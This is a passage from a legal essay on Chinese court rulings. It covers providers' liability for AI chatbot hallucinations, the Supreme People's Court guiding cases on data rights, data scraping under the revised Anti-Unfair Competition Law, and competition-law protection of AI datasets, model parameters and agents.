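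These reasons would not protect every company. If an airline programmed its chatbot to offer 200 yuan for a delayed suitcase, the offer would come from the airline. A customer service bot with general instructions to settle complaints is a harder case, because it might make up the figure itself. The Hangzhou judges said that attitudes and business practice did not yet justify Liang's reliance. That could change as more companies let software deal with their customers.

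Liang could still win if the company was liable for the false information itself. Under Chinese product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even without being at fault. The court refused to apply that rule because it regarded the chatbot as a service. Unlike a kettle, a general chatbot has no specific purpose or workable quality standard. The court added that the information chatbots generate is not usually highly dangerous, that providers have limited ability to foresee or control it, and that strict liability could hold back the industry.

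The point about control is debatable, because the company chose to release a system it could not fully control, and Liang had even less control over it. But a company held liable for every false statement, however carefully it had built the system, might offer no general chatbot at all. Xiao Wan, a judge at the court, warned of this chilling effect and argued that a fault rule lets the standard of care rise as the technology improves.

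Under that rule, Liang had to show that the company had been careless. He claimed a purely economic loss: a missed chance to apply, and the cost of checking the information and going to court. The judges distinguished this from injury to body, property or reputation and would not treat the loss itself as a sign of wrongdoing, so the claim depended on whether the company had breached a duty of care.

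The court said that duty requires a provider to check strictly for content that the law prohibits, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to make answers more reliable. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, adds that the court expects more of services in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

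The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the chat screen. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The court found these precautions sufficient.

A standing notice seems a weak response to a chatbot that offers 100,000 yuan if it is wrong. The court required specific, timely warnings where important interests are at stake, but according to CTILS, the court meant professional questions about personal or property safety. Choosing a college does not fit that description well, though it matters a great deal to a family.

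Liang would have lost anyway, because he offered no evidence that anyone had missed a chance to apply or that he had incurred extra costs. The court also found that the false information had not materially affected the application. Neither side appealed.

### A lawyer and an explosion

Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing with no criminal record, often searched for his own name. On 25 September 2024, the Chinese search engine Baidu was suggesting searches about whether he had been convicted and when he had left prison, according to Red Star News's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026), which draws on the judgment.

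Five days later, a search for the length of his sentence brought up a reply from Baidu's "AI Smart Answer", a box that shows generated text alongside the search results. According to the reply, lawyer Li Xiaoliang had received three years in prison for causing an explosion. The box also showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robes. A search about his release from prison had produced the correct answer that he was still practising and that nothing indicated he had ever been in prison.

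Reports differ on where the explosion claim came from. People's Court Daily's *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026) says the chatbot invented the criminal sentence and that there was no real judgment behind it. But a screenshot of the answer included a link titled as a criminal judgment against a Li Xiaoliang for causing an explosion, and Baidu told the appeal court that its model had matched the lawyer's photograph to a source about someone of the same name. If Baidu was right, the model damaged the lawyer's reputation by confusing two people rather than by making up a crime.

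Li Xiaoliang sued Baidu in the Nanjing Jiangbei New Area court. He wanted the company to delete the falsehoods, apologise publicly and pay more than 450,000 yuan. Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) reports that he asked for the apology to be kept at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months.

Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable accidents of an early technology, and that the law should treat it as a neutral provider of technical services. It also blamed the query, saying that the main terms were the name and the length of the prison sentence, and that "lawyer" was less important. Li Xiaoliang replied that he would hardly search for his own prison sentence unprompted, and that he had clicked on a phrase Baidu suggested.

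The court held that Baidu had damaged his reputation. The photograph identified him and the answer appeared publicly online, so it was bound to lower people's opinion of him. The court found Baidu at fault because the company had used AI to combine the text and the photograph. An ordinary search engine lists what other sites have published, but Baidu had produced something new and so had a higher duty to check it.

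Baidu had already deleted the false answer, so the court ordered only a written apology. Li Xiaoliang received no money because he had not proved any loss. The court also took into account that the technology was at an early stage and that Baidu had corrected the answer.

The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court dismissed Baidu's appeal, and the ruling was public by 9 May 2026. Baidu apologised only after Li Xiaoliang applied to have the judgment enforced, and it has asked for a retrial. On 22 September a Red Star News reporter asked Baidu's chatbot who Li was. It found nothing directly relevant, although it answered questions about other lawyers. Li suspects that Baidu has blocked his name, which could make it harder for clients to find him, and he may sue again.

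### Why only Baidu lost

When the SPC issued its September 2026 Opinions on AI disputes, People's Court Daily mentioned the two cases together because one court had cleared the provider and the other had not. The drafters explained that different uses of AI call for different liability rules. That does not explain why the outcomes differed, because both courts asked whether the provider was at fault.

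Li Xiaoliang had complained to Baidu repeatedly, but sources disagree on whether he sent a lawyer's letter before or after the false answer appeared. People's Court Daily reports that he sent it after seeing the answer. Red Star News, citing the judgment, dates the letter to 27 September, three days before the answer. If that date is right, the letter warned Baidu that its service was linking him with crime, but could not have asked it to remove this particular answer.

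The court's treatment of the suggested searches is stronger evidence that ignoring a complaint did not decide the case. Li Xiaoliang had complained about these searches too, and said they kept coming back, but the court held that they did not infringe his rights. If ignoring a complaint had been decisive, the searches should have been among the strongest parts of his claim. Liang had also objected immediately, but he did so to the chatbot, and the Hangzhou court did not treat his objection as notice to the company.

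Foreseeability explains a little more of the difference between the two cases. Neither company could have predicted the exact sentence its model would produce, and the Hangzhou court counted this in the provider's favour. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, argues that Baidu should nevertheless have foreseen the danger of false answers about criminal records and taken precautions. But a provider can just as easily foresee that a chatbot will get some facts about colleges wrong.

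Accusations of crime are a narrow category, so a provider can screen for them more easily than it can check every fact a user might ask about. It can detect words such as "sentenced" near a person's name and apply extra checks. Scholars quoted by Legal Daily suggest requiring an authoritative database or several independent sources. In this case, Baidu might have avoided much of the trouble by leaving out the photograph unless the source clearly concerned the same man.

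The technology does not distinguish the cases, because Baidu's system also drew on web pages to answer questions, much like the retrieval method that counted in the Hangzhou company's favour. If Baidu's account of the namesake is correct, retrieval helped cause the mistake by finding a document about the wrong person.

The kind of harm seems to matter most. A false accusation of a serious crime injures a person's reputation as soon as it is public, so the court found an infringement without requiring Li Xiaoliang to prove that he had lost a client. Liang claimed only an economic loss and had to prove it. Neither man received compensation, because neither proved a financial loss.

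The kind of harm also affects which precautions are useful. The notices told Liang that answers might be wrong, and he could check this one against the college's own admissions information. Similar notices would have done little for Li Xiaoliang, because his potential clients were the people who needed to doubt the answer, and he couldn't make them check it.

Baidu could fairly complain that the Nanjing court did not specify what precautions would have been enough. As reported, the court moved quickly from finding that Baidu combined the text and picture to concluding that it was at fault. If producing a damaging falsehood is enough to put a provider at fault, liability is close to strict. According to MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026), the ruling stops short of that. This is probably right, since the court based the higher duty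 on Baidu's active role and the public setting, but a provider would still struggle to work out from the judgment which precautions to take. Articles 3, 4 and 7 of the September 2026 Opinions now set out general rules on fault, personality rights and the liability of generative AI providers.

If Liang's chatbot had told him that the head of the college had been convicted of bribery, the accusation would have been as serious as the one against Li Xiaoliang, but only Liang would have seen it. The Nanjing court stressed that Baidu's answer box was public, and it is unclear whether a statement in a private conversation would be enough to damage someone's reputation in law.

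If Liang then repeated the accusation in a video, he would probably be liable himself. The Beijing Internet Court described such a case in *AI生成不是免责事由！* in March 2026. A man had asked an AI tool for a script about a livestreamer who had died, and the script claimed that her agency had pushed her to keep broadcasting when a doctor had told her to rest. He read the script out in a video without checking it, and the agency sued. He pointed out that the tool had drawn on several published articles, but the court held that anyone who publishes AI-generated claims must verify them. It ordered him to apologise and pay some compensation. The agency had sued only him, so the court did not have to decide whether the company that supplied the AI tool should share liability.

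## The six guiding cases on data of August 2025

The rulings on pictures, voices and chatbots mostly come from lower courts, and other judges need not follow them. The SPC went further on data on 28 August 2025, when it published six guiding cases, numbered 262 to 267, which judges hearing similar disputes must consult. They were its 47th batch of guiding cases and the first on protecting data rights. According to China Daily's *SPC releases landmark data-related cases to guide adjudication* (2025), the SPC wanted to give judges clear guidance on who owns data, who may use them and how to protect personal information. Courts had concluded twice as many data cases in 2024 as in 2021.

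In a guideline on private companies earlier that month, the SPC had said that China would draft general rules for disputes over data rights (Cao, 2025, *Top court boosts protection for private sector innovators*). Rules are slow to write, which is a reason Zhang Jun has given for announcing policy through published cases, according to *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases* (Supreme People's Court Monitor).

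### Fifty thousand videos

In Guiding Case No. 262, a technology company with a short-video app sued a media company that ran a competing one. *Interpretation of the "Data Clause" of the Anti-Unfair Competition Act* (Feng, Deng and Xue, 2026) gives details of what is evidently the same dispute. The defendant's app had 50,392 videos that matched the plaintiff's and contained a code specific to the plaintiff's app. Of the 19,079 user profiles that came with them, 15,924 had the same nicknames and avatars as on the plaintiff's app. There were also 127 identical comments, including the punctuation.

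The SPC does not name the parties, but the facts fit a lawsuit that ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, brought against the owners of the app Shuabao. *Court bans short video app Shuabao from ripping content from Douyin* (Tony Xu, 2019) reports that Shuabao's owners said users had uploaded the videos. That could explain the matching videos, since people do post the same clip on several apps, but it less easily explained the matching comments and the Douyin watermarks on the videos. In June 2019, the Haidian District court in Beijing ordered Shuabao's owners to stop downloading Douyin's videos and comments while the case continued.

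Copyright was an awkward basis for the main claim because users had made most of the videos. The court relied instead on Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the general clause, which requires businesses to act in good faith and follow business ethics. It held that the plaintiff had a business interest in the collection as a whole, because the plaintiff had spent heavily on gathering, storing and presenting the videos and a collection of that size had commercial value of its own. The court found that the defendant had competed unfairly by taking the collection without permission from the platform or its users and offering the public a substitute for the plaintiff's app.

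Ye and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun, say the interest is protected as a business interest but falls short of an absolute property right. They identify the judgment as one by the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. Leslie Xu's *A New Breakthrough* (2025) and CMS's *China's Supreme Court releases six Guiding Cases on data rights* summarise all six cases and mention no damages in any of them.

### Users who take their data with them

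The defendant won Guiding Case No. 263, although its service also copied data from another company's platform. The service offered "account linking", which let users authorise the defendant to synchronise their data from the other platform. A photographer might use such a service to keep albums on two sites up to date.

The court accepted that the first platform had a protected interest in its data, but held that the platform could not stop users from moving or processing their own data in a reasonable way. The synchronised data went only into the user's own account and did not enter the defendant's public data resources. CMS draws three conditions from the ruling: users must explicitly authorise the transfer, the processing must stay within what they would reasonably expect, and the service must not disrupt competition.

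If Shuabao's defence had been true, its position would have been somewhat closer to this case. The number of videos and the fact that Shuabao showed them to everyone would still have mattered, but a court would find it much harder to condemn an app for accepting videos that users chose to bring to it.

The ruling also weakens an older test that platforms liked to use in court. Under "triple authorisation", a company that wanted user data from a platform needed the user's consent for the platform to share it, the platform's permission, and the user's further consent to the new recipient. Xiang Qin (2022), in *三重授权原则在个人信息处理中的限制适用*, argued that this test should apply only to data sharing on open platforms, and that user consent and platform permission could sometimes stand in for each other. No. 263 seems consistent with this view, at least where the data end up in the user's own account. If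 the platform's permission were always necessary, a platform could keep its users from leaving by refusing it.

Luo (2026), in *Data Portability, User Authorization and Competition*, discusses the case as one about data portability, a person's ability to move their data between services. It will be difficult to decide which data are the user's own. The photographer's pictures clearly are, but other people's comments on them are less clearly so, and a list of followers contains information about hundreds of people who never authorised anything.

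### The price of steel

In Guiding Case No. 264, a steel company sued an e-commerce company that had collected ex-factory steel prices, standardized them and used them in a commercial data product. Guo Yanfang (2026) notes in *案例分析视角下的主体数据权益限定* that the steel company brought an ordinary liability claim rather than one for unfair competition. It therefore had to show that the e-commerce company had infringed one of the steel company's rights or interests.

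It could not. The prices were not trade secrets, because they were already public and revealed nothing about costs or manufacturing processes. The defendant had collected them lawfully, used them reasonably and caused the steel company no legally recognised harm. The court added that information should generally flow freely unless it is a state secret, a trade secret or personal information, because too much control creates "data barriers".

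Leslie Xu's heading for the case describes data products formed through lawful processing as "protected", but the ruling gave the e-commerce company only a defence. The company may go on selling its price tables, but the ruling does not establish that it could stop a competitor from copying them. For that it would need a ruling like the Hangzhou appeal judgment in the SPC's case database that Ye and colleagues cite. The court in that case held that a platform had a property interest, for the purposes of competition law, in a data product it had made from raw transaction records through extensive processing and analysis.

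Guo sees No. 264 as a signal that courts will put the Data Twenty into practice by protecting those who process data. The outcome fits that policy, but a court could have reached it without the policy, because a manufacturer that publishes its prices has little basis for objecting when others read and record them.

### A sign-up form, a credit check and a password

Two of the cases concern when an app may collect personal information without separate consent. The Personal Information Protection Law allows this if a company needs the information to conclude or perform a contract with the person.

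In No. 265, a man named Luo signed up for an English-learning service that required him to state his occupation, reason for learning, school stage and level of English before he could use it. The company said it needed the answers to make automated recommendations. The Beijing Internet Court asked whether the service could perform its basic functions, or any extra functions the user had chosen, without the information. It consulted government rules from 2021, which list the user's mobile phone number as the only information a learning app needs. Recommendations were not part of the basic service, so the company had infringed Luo's rights in his personal information. The court did not regard Luo's filling in the form as voluntary consent because the form gave him no way to refuse.

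In No. 266, a user named Huang lost a similar claim against a credit company that let customers receive goods or services first and pay later. The court found that the company needed the information it had collected about Huang's creditworthiness to decide sensibly whether to advance the money. The company had also given conspicuous notice, in bold and coloured text, and had collected the information in the least intrusive way. The same test therefore allowed a lender to collect more information from its customers than a language school could.

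These cases also matter to disputes between companies. *Top court emphasizes need to protect personal information* (Cao, 2025) reports the SPC's view that data can circulate efficiently only if personal information is safe. More directly, a platform that sues a scraper has to show that it holds the data lawfully. The language school would struggle to show this for answers it had forced its users to give.

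No. 267 is about enforcing a judgment. A court had found that an online account belonged to a cultural media company and ordered a person named You to hand it over. This person supplied the password, but the court held that this was not enough because the account was still tied to the old real-name verification and mobile number. The company would not have had full and independent control, since someone who controls the linked phone can often reset the password. The court asked the platform to help change the verified identity, and under the ruling a court can require such help if the losing party refuses to cooperate.

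### When is it unfair to use a platform's data?

Guiding cases 262 to 264 and other rulings together give a fair idea of what would happen if the delivery firm from the earlier example sued a rival for copying its couriers' route records.

The firm would first have to prove that it held the records lawfully. Feng and colleagues explain that this requires actual control, such as storage and access limits, and a legitimate source. Platforms usually rely on their user agreements to show a legitimate source, while the firm would rely on its arrangements with the couriers. If it had tracked them after working hours without telling them, its claim to those records could fail before the court considered the rival.

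The firm would also need to show investment. In a case before the Guangzhou Internet Court, a cloud gaming service let people play another company's game without downloading it, and collected their account and game data with their permission. The game's owner claimed this was unfair competition and lost on that point. The court regarded the players as the main source of the raw data, and the service had not broken through any protection or interfered with the owner's own collection. The rival might try the same argument, since the route records come largely from the couriers' activity. The firm could answer that it built the app, ran the servers and cleaned years of records. Its position would be stronger still for its table of average speeds by street and hour, because no courier produced that table.

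How the rival got the records could well decide the case. 央视新闻's *绕开电商平台风控机制爬取知名电商平台数据 法院判赔500万* (2026), a state television report, describes a later dispute in which a price-comparison company collected product names, pictures, prices and discounts from a large shopping platform. Any shopper could see much of this, just as anyone could see the steel prices. But the company had got round the platform's defences against automated collection by imitating ordinary users. It had also intercepted users' cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a visitor. The intermediate court in Ningbo found that the company had obstructed the platform's security and invaded some consumers' privacy. The platform's two operators had asked for 20 million yuan and were awarded 5 million, along with an order for the company to stop.

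The court would then ask whether the rival's product replaces the firm's, the "substantial substitution" that counted against the defendant in No. 262. Ye and colleagues break this down into harm to the holder's competitive interests, a breach of business ethics and good faith, and the use of someone else's data to gain an advantage in a way that disrupts the market. In their most expensive example, from Shenzhen, a company had to pay 19.5 million yuan for scraping quantitative trading data from another platform and giving its own members a "clone" of the service.

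A clone is an easy case, but the case is harder if a navigation company, rather than a rival delivery firm, takes the route records, because the delivery firm would lose no parcel customers to it. Liu Jianchen (2025), in *反不正当竞争法一般条款的保护限度*, thinks courts protect businesses too generously in such situations. Liu would protect only the market in which a business mainly operates, since that is enough to keep it investing, and would let others use the by-products of its main activity. To find the main market, a court would start from common sense, check it against where the business earns or invests its money, and finish with a hypothetical test. On this view, the navigation company could probably use the records, at least until the delivery firm had built a real business in traffic data.

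That seems unfair to the firm if the navigation company broke into its servers. The article *数据抓取行为的正当性判断* criticises the substitution test on other grounds, arguing that it puts too much weight on direct competition and does not explain why taking the data was wrong. It would assume that some scraping is acceptable and ask whether the scraper exceeded a reasonable limit, considering how much and what kind of data it took and how much it burdened the holder's systems. This looks better suited to the navigation company's case, because it would allow taking a few thousand records from a public page but not ten years of records through a hacked login.

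Finally, a court considers the effects on users and on competition in general. In No. 263 this helped the defendant, because account linking was convenient for users and did not harm the first platform's core interests. The rival delivery firm cannot make the same argument, because even though its customers might get their parcels sooner, the couriers never agreed to have their movements copied.

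These considerations are not a formula. The platform in No. 263 lost even though it had a legitimate interest in its data. The steel case was not about competition, so it applies here only by analogy.

### The data clause

The legislature has since given courts a more specific rule. Article 13(3) of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, took effect on 15 October, seven weeks after the SPC released the guiding cases. It forbids a business to obtain or use another business's lawfully held data through fraud, coercion, avoiding or breaking technical management measures, or other improper means, if doing so harms the other business's legitimate rights and interests and disrupts market competition.

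Before that, judges had relied mainly on the general clause. For *我国反不正当竞争法商业数据专条的制度构建* (2023), Wei Yuanshan searched legal databases and found 32 disputes over commercial data. Courts approved the scraping in only four. Wei complained that the general clause produced inconsistent rulings, gave businesses little idea of what they could do, and made it hard for regulators to step in.

Under the general clause, a judge had to decide what business ethics required of a scraper in an industry where scraping was common but disputed. The new clause names specific conduct for the judge to look for. A fake website that tricks people into handing over data counts as fraud, and disguising a program as thousands of real users to get past access controls counts as avoidance. The words "lawfully holds" also let the court protect a platform without deciding who owns what its users posted. Feng and colleagues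 say that the clause protects the holder's interest in controlling and using data it has invested in, not ownership of the data.

Guiding Case No. 262 would probably have the same outcome today. The Haidian court had already concluded in 2019 that Shuabao took the videos by technical means, and the harm to Douyin was plain.

The clause's meaning is less clear for a page that anyone can open. Many websites publish a robots file, a short text that lists the pages automated programs should leave alone but doesn't block access to them. Kong Xiangjun, a scholar whom Feng and colleagues cite, thinks such a file can count as a management measure because the holder only needs to declare its rights, not make scraping impossible. Feng and colleagues describe the clause as covering acts that avoid or break "effective" measures, or equivalent acts, against the holder's will. They also warn that if ignoring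 a platform's restrictions were enough to establish a violation, without a proper look at the damage, each platform could decide alone how open its data should be. A steelmaker could then restrict scraping of its price list just by adding a robots file, which would remove much of the effect of No. 264.

The harm requirement should prevent the worst of this. Kong would also make exceptions where someone takes too little to cause substantial damage, does not interfere with the holder's normal business, or otherwise acts in good faith. The clause does not state these exceptions, so judges would have to read them into it.

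The old questions about substitution therefore remain. According to Feng and colleagues, when a scraper has collected public data by legitimate means, courts then consider how much it took, how valuable the data were and what it did with them. The phrase "other improper means" leaves room for this. Wei had wanted a data clause without a catch-all. The legislature kept one, which makes sense because scraping methods change quickly, but the catch-all brings back some of the uncertainty that Wei hoped to remove.

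Damages depend on the holder's actual loss or the other side's profit. If the court can't establish either, it may award up to 5 million yuan. A holder with good evidence can recover much more. In an earlier case that Feng and colleagues describe, a company had disguised its program as real users of the social platform Weibo and sold access to the data. The company advertised on its website that it had handled more than 2.1 billion requests by May 2019, and listed its price per hundred requests. From these figures, the court in Shenzhen calculated a total of over 20 million yuan and awarded the full 20 million the plaintiff had requested. The defendant disputed the figure but never produced its accounts, and the Guangdong High Court dismissed its appeal.

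Courts have begun to use the revised rules. MLex's *China court applies new competition rules in platform scraping case* (2026) reported in June that a court had found an individual liable for taking and using user data from a professional networking platform.

### A claim that a bank can't hold

Suppose the delivery firm wants to borrow 10 million yuan and offers its route records as security. The right to operate data, as the National Data Administration defines it, would let the firm do this. The data clause only gives the firm a claim against a particular business that has used improper means and caused harm. Until that happens, the firm has nothing to enforce, and the bank would have to value a lawsuit that may never arise.

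If the firm defaulted, the bank could take over a copy of the records. It might then hold them lawfully and could perhaps sue a scraper itself, though a court would ask what the bank had invested in them. The bank would have more trouble with a company that had bought copied records in good faith, since that company had not deceived anyone or broken through any safeguards. The bank would first have to persuade a court that the innocent buyer's use was improper, whereas an owner of goods can often demand them back from a stranger who has them.

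A sale is less of a problem than a loan. The firm can sell access to the records under a contract that forbids the customer to pass them on, and sue if the customer does. The competition-law clause covers many of the outsiders who take the records without a contract. Together, contract and competition law protect a seller reasonably well, and companies traded data before anyone proposed to register property rights in it. But the buyer gets the seller's promises rather than a right it can resell with confidence, and those promises may be worth little if the seller goes bankrupt.

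The reply is that judging case by case can keep data moving, whereas a property right might restrict it. With full ownership of its data, the platform in No. 263 could have blocked account linking, and the steel company could have charged others for repeating its prices. The article *数据不正当竞争纠纷的司法实践与反思* similarly argues that judges should ask whether the defendant behaved fairly, instead of whether it infringed a right, and should consider consumers and technical innovation. It also favours data portability, which the ruling in No. 263 has since supported.

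This is a good argument against absolute ownership but a weaker one against a limited right, because the law could include exceptions for public facts and for users who want to move their own data, much as copyright has exceptions. Under case-by-case protection, a company that can't tell in advance whether it may use some data will often leave it alone or pay a lawyer to find out, and neither does much to help data circulate. The National Data Administration lists lower transaction costs as one of the purposes of registration.

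Data would be harder to hand over than the account in No. 267, even if the right to it were registered. In that case, the court could have the platform replace one verified name with another, and the old holder lost control. But a firm that sells its route records can keep a copy, and the buyer may have no way of knowing.

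## Datasets, model parameters and AI agents in competition law

An AI company's speech dataset or trained model is a set of files, as easy to copy as the delivery firm's route records. A rival who obtains the files saves most of the time and money their maker spent. Beijing courts have decided one dispute over a dataset and another over a model. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court heard a different kind of dispute in April 2026. The company behind an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, says a keyboard app lured the agent's users away, but it does not accuse anyone of copying.

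### 1,505 hours of Mandarin

Datatang, a Beijing data company, recorded people speaking Mandarin, with their permission. Developers use such recordings to train speech recognition systems. The company put money and staff into the work, which produced 1,505 hours of audio. It registered the dataset and received a data intellectual property certificate, which names the holder. More than twenty provinces and cities have tried out such registers since 2022.

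Yinmu, a Shanghai company that stores and labels data for others, offered 200 hours of the recordings for download on its own website. According to Datatang, Yinmu used the downloads to get people to register as members. Datatang had already published those 200 hours on its own site under an open-source licence, which let others use them for non-commercial purposes if they credited Datatang.

Datatang sued in the Beijing Internet Court, which heard the case on 14 December 2023. The company claimed a property right in data under Article 127 of the Civil Code, copyright and a trade secret, and also alleged unfair competition. The city's High Court describes the dispute in *科技法治典型案例集* (2026), a casebook from the Beijing authorities, and sees Datatang's reliance on so many grounds as a sign that the law has no right designed for data.

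The copyright claim failed because a collection counts as a work only if someone selected or arranged its contents in an original way, and the judges found no originality in this one. Many training datasets will have the same problem. A speech recogniser has to understand ordinary people saying ordinary things, so a dataset that reflected its maker's personal taste would probably be less useful for training one.

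The trade secret claim failed because Datatang had told the public where to download the 200 hours of data and how to train on them. The other 1,305 hours might still have qualified as a trade secret, but Yinmu had not offered those.

Unfair competition was the remaining ground. Hong Wu (2024), in *Data Intellectual Property Registration and Remedies*, reads the case as setting an order for future disputes. On this reading, a court first considers copyright for a public dataset with an original selection, then trade secrets for one that outsiders cannot readily get, and applies competition law to the rest.

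The court applied Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the general clause, and treated compliance with the open-source licence as an important sign of whether a company had behaved ethically. Yinmu said it had credited Datatang and made no commercial use of the recordings, but the judges found that it had acted without permission and harmed Datatang, consumers and the market for data services. They gave some weight to Yinmu's line of business, which makes sense because free downloads that bring new members to a data company's website look fairly commercial.

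Three differences help explain why Datatang could object to the reuse of recordings it had given away, while the steel company in Guiding Case No. 264 could not stop others from using its published prices. First, Datatang had attached conditions to its recordings. Second, it had paid to create them as a product, while the steel company's prices were a by-product of selling steel. Third, Yinmu passed on the recordings unchanged, while the e-commerce company standardised the prices and built something new from them.

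Yinmu had to pay 100,000 yuan in damages and 2,300 yuan in costs. The court refused to order an apology because Datatang had suffered only a financial loss. It did not need to order Yinmu to stop, since Yinmu had deleted the files when it received the court papers. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on appeal.

### What the certificate proved

The Beijing Internet Court was the first Chinese court to rule on the effect of a data intellectual property certificate. It accepted Datatang's certificate as preliminary evidence that the company had collected and held the recordings. Wu adds that such a certificate can also be initial proof that the data came from a lawful source.

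Yinmu claimed that Datatang had collected the recordings unlawfully. Datatang answered that it had removed the details that could identify the speakers. Yinmu produced no evidence to contradict this, so the court accepted that the collection was lawful. If Yinmu had found a dozen speakers who had never agreed to be recorded, the certificate would have been weak evidence of lawful collection.

According to the High Court's account, the judges wanted to make registration useful in court. They did not give the certificate more weight because China's law on data property was still immature and they did not want an administrative record to settle questions the legislature had left open. The account suggests that certificates might one day create a presumption of ownership, as entries in a land register do. The data regulator addresses that question in its draft of November 2026.

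The judges' caution seems sensible. A registration body can check an applicant's documents, but it cannot realistically listen to 1,505 hours of audio or contact the speakers. If its certificate were conclusive, a company that had copied a dataset could register it first and then sue the company that made it.

The certificate made it easier for Datatang to prove facts that it could probably have proved anyway with its contracts with the speakers, its payroll and the original files. It had no bearing on the harder question of whether Yinmu had kept to the licence.

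### A selfie as a cartoon

On 15 June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, launched an effect that turned a user's face into a manga character in real time. On 4 August, a company called Yiruike added a "girl manga" effect to its camera app, B612. The two effects produced nearly the same faces.

The company behind Douyin suspected that Yiruike had copied the model itself. Such a model has a structure (the arrangement of its layers) and parameters (the numbers within those layers, which are set during training). Many of the layers are convolutional, which means they slide small grids of numbers across a picture to detect edges and curves and, in later layers, eyes and mouths. To train its model, Douyin had artists draw manga characters by hand and matched the drawings with data from real faces, according to Wininger in *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*. A rival that copied the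 trained parameters would not have to repeat this work.

Douyin sued Yiruike in Beijing's Chaoyang District court for copyright infringement and unfair competition, seeking more than 5 million yuan. It won only on the unfair competition claim and was awarded 1.5 million yuan plus 100,000 yuan in costs. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court dismissed Yiruike's appeal on 31 March 2025. The Beijing casebook calls the appeal ruling the first final judgment in China to protect a model's structure and parameters.

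### How to show that someone copied a model

Similar pictures alone would not have been enough, because two companies can both achieve the same big-eyed style. The trial judge studied image processing, consulted engineers, and had experts compare the two effects and the models behind them.

The experts found that the pictures shared small defects as well as a style. The models also matched closely in their structure, resolution, activation functions (the formulas that determine how strongly each unit responds) and the data in their convolutional layers. The match in the convolutional data is the most telling, because training usually starts from random values, so two teams with different drawings would end up with different parameters even if they had chosen the same structure. The shared defects are persuasive because nobody sets out to reproduce them, and the same is true of the identical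 punctuation in the comments that Shuabao took from Douyin.

Yiruike said that an outside company had developed its model independently. The court told Yiruike it had to prove this, but Yiruike never produced adequate records of the training data, tuning or other development work. After considering Yiruike's possible access to Douyin's model, the match between the two models and the missing records, the appeal judges concluded that Yiruike had very probably used Douyin's structure and parameters directly, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*.

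The shift in the burden of proof helped Douyin a great deal, and it seems fair. A company that trained its own model can usually show its training data and some failed versions, while an outsider cannot prove that they don't exist. The shift could be hard on a small developer that keeps poor records, but the developer would bear the burden only if its model already matched someone else's.

### Why competition law and not copyright

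Copyright is poorly suited to protecting a trained model. Wu Lili and Zheng Tianyu (2026) of the law firm Han Kun point out that it protects the way code or data are expressed, but not the algorithm or the information in them. A person's expression is hard to find in a model. The artists expressed something in their drawings, but Yiruike did not publish the drawings, and the parameters are numbers that software calculated. Nobody chose those numbers for their effect, the way Li chose the words that produced his portrait of a woman at dusk.

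Wu Lili and Zheng add that patents can't easily cover a dataset or a bare algorithm. They see more promise in trade secret protection, which requires neither registration nor publication. They cite a Shenzhen case in which a company won this protection for a recommendation algorithm, even though the algorithm built on existing models. The defendant's development team had included people from the claimant. Trade secret protection works best when the secret stays on the company's servers. A company that ships its model inside an app, which anyone can download and take apart, may struggle to show that it kept the model secret.

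The Beijing judges therefore protected a "competitive interest" under Article 2. Douyin had invested heavily in the model, which brought it users, income and a technical lead. Yiruike saved itself the cost of drawing and training, then used the result to compete for the same users within weeks. The judges found that this breached the ethics generally accepted in AI development and hurt consumers in the long run, presumably because companies will invest less in new effects if rivals can take them at once.

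The interest does not cover manga effects in general, so a rival could hire its own artists to draw in the same style and train its own model on their work. The High Court's account warns that competition law is no "universal key" for new technology, and says that similarity is lawful when it comes from public research, legitimate improvements or substantial differences in function.

A case would be harder to decide if a rival put a million selfies through Douyin's effect and trained a new model on the results, a technique called distillation. The new model's parameters would be different, so the experts' comparison would find no match. Yet the rival would have avoided paying for the artists, which is part of what the court held against Yiruike. The judgment condemns the direct use of another company's structure and parameters, and a court could read it as covering distillation or as excluding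 it.

### The agent and the keyboard

The claimant in the Hangzhou case developed the AI agent, called "K" in Merits & Tree's summary, which combines search, research, writing, translation and picture editing. The first two defendants develop and run an app for typing Chinese. Such an app converts the sounds a user types into characters and offers suggestions, so it appears on the screen whenever the user types in another app.

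This keyboard also contained its own AI model, "W", which answered questions and helped with writing, much as K did. K's developer says that during normal use of K, the keyboard's search suggestions automatically took users to W and covered K's interface. It calls this traffic hijacking and wants the defendants to stop, publish a statement and pay 100 million yuan, including costs. The third defendant, which let users of the app redeem reward points, seems to have been the least involved.

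The court held the hearing on 23 April 2026 and reserved judgment because the claim was new and the technical facts were hard to establish. It seems not to have issued a judgment by early December. The published account of the hearing omits the defence, but the defendants could argue that making suggestions is a normal function of a keyboard app, that users were free to ignore the suggestions, and that some users preferred W.

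That argument would be decent if the keyboard had only displayed a suggestion, but it is weaker if W opened on its own and covered K. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law's internet clause forbids a business to use technical means to obstruct or disrupt another's online product. In one of the SPC's typical competition cases of 9 September 2026, a company used a "transcoding" technique to stop another company's product from working normally and to interfere with users' choices. The court applied the clause's catch-all provision and found unfair competition. If K's developer can prove what it alleges, its claim looks similar.

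The SPC also said that courts should use that catch-all and the general clause with caution. A judge might therefore want to know whether W opened when the user tapped a suggestion or when the user began to type, and whether the user could close it with one tap. A recording of a few ordinary sessions could show both, though the defendants may since have changed the app.

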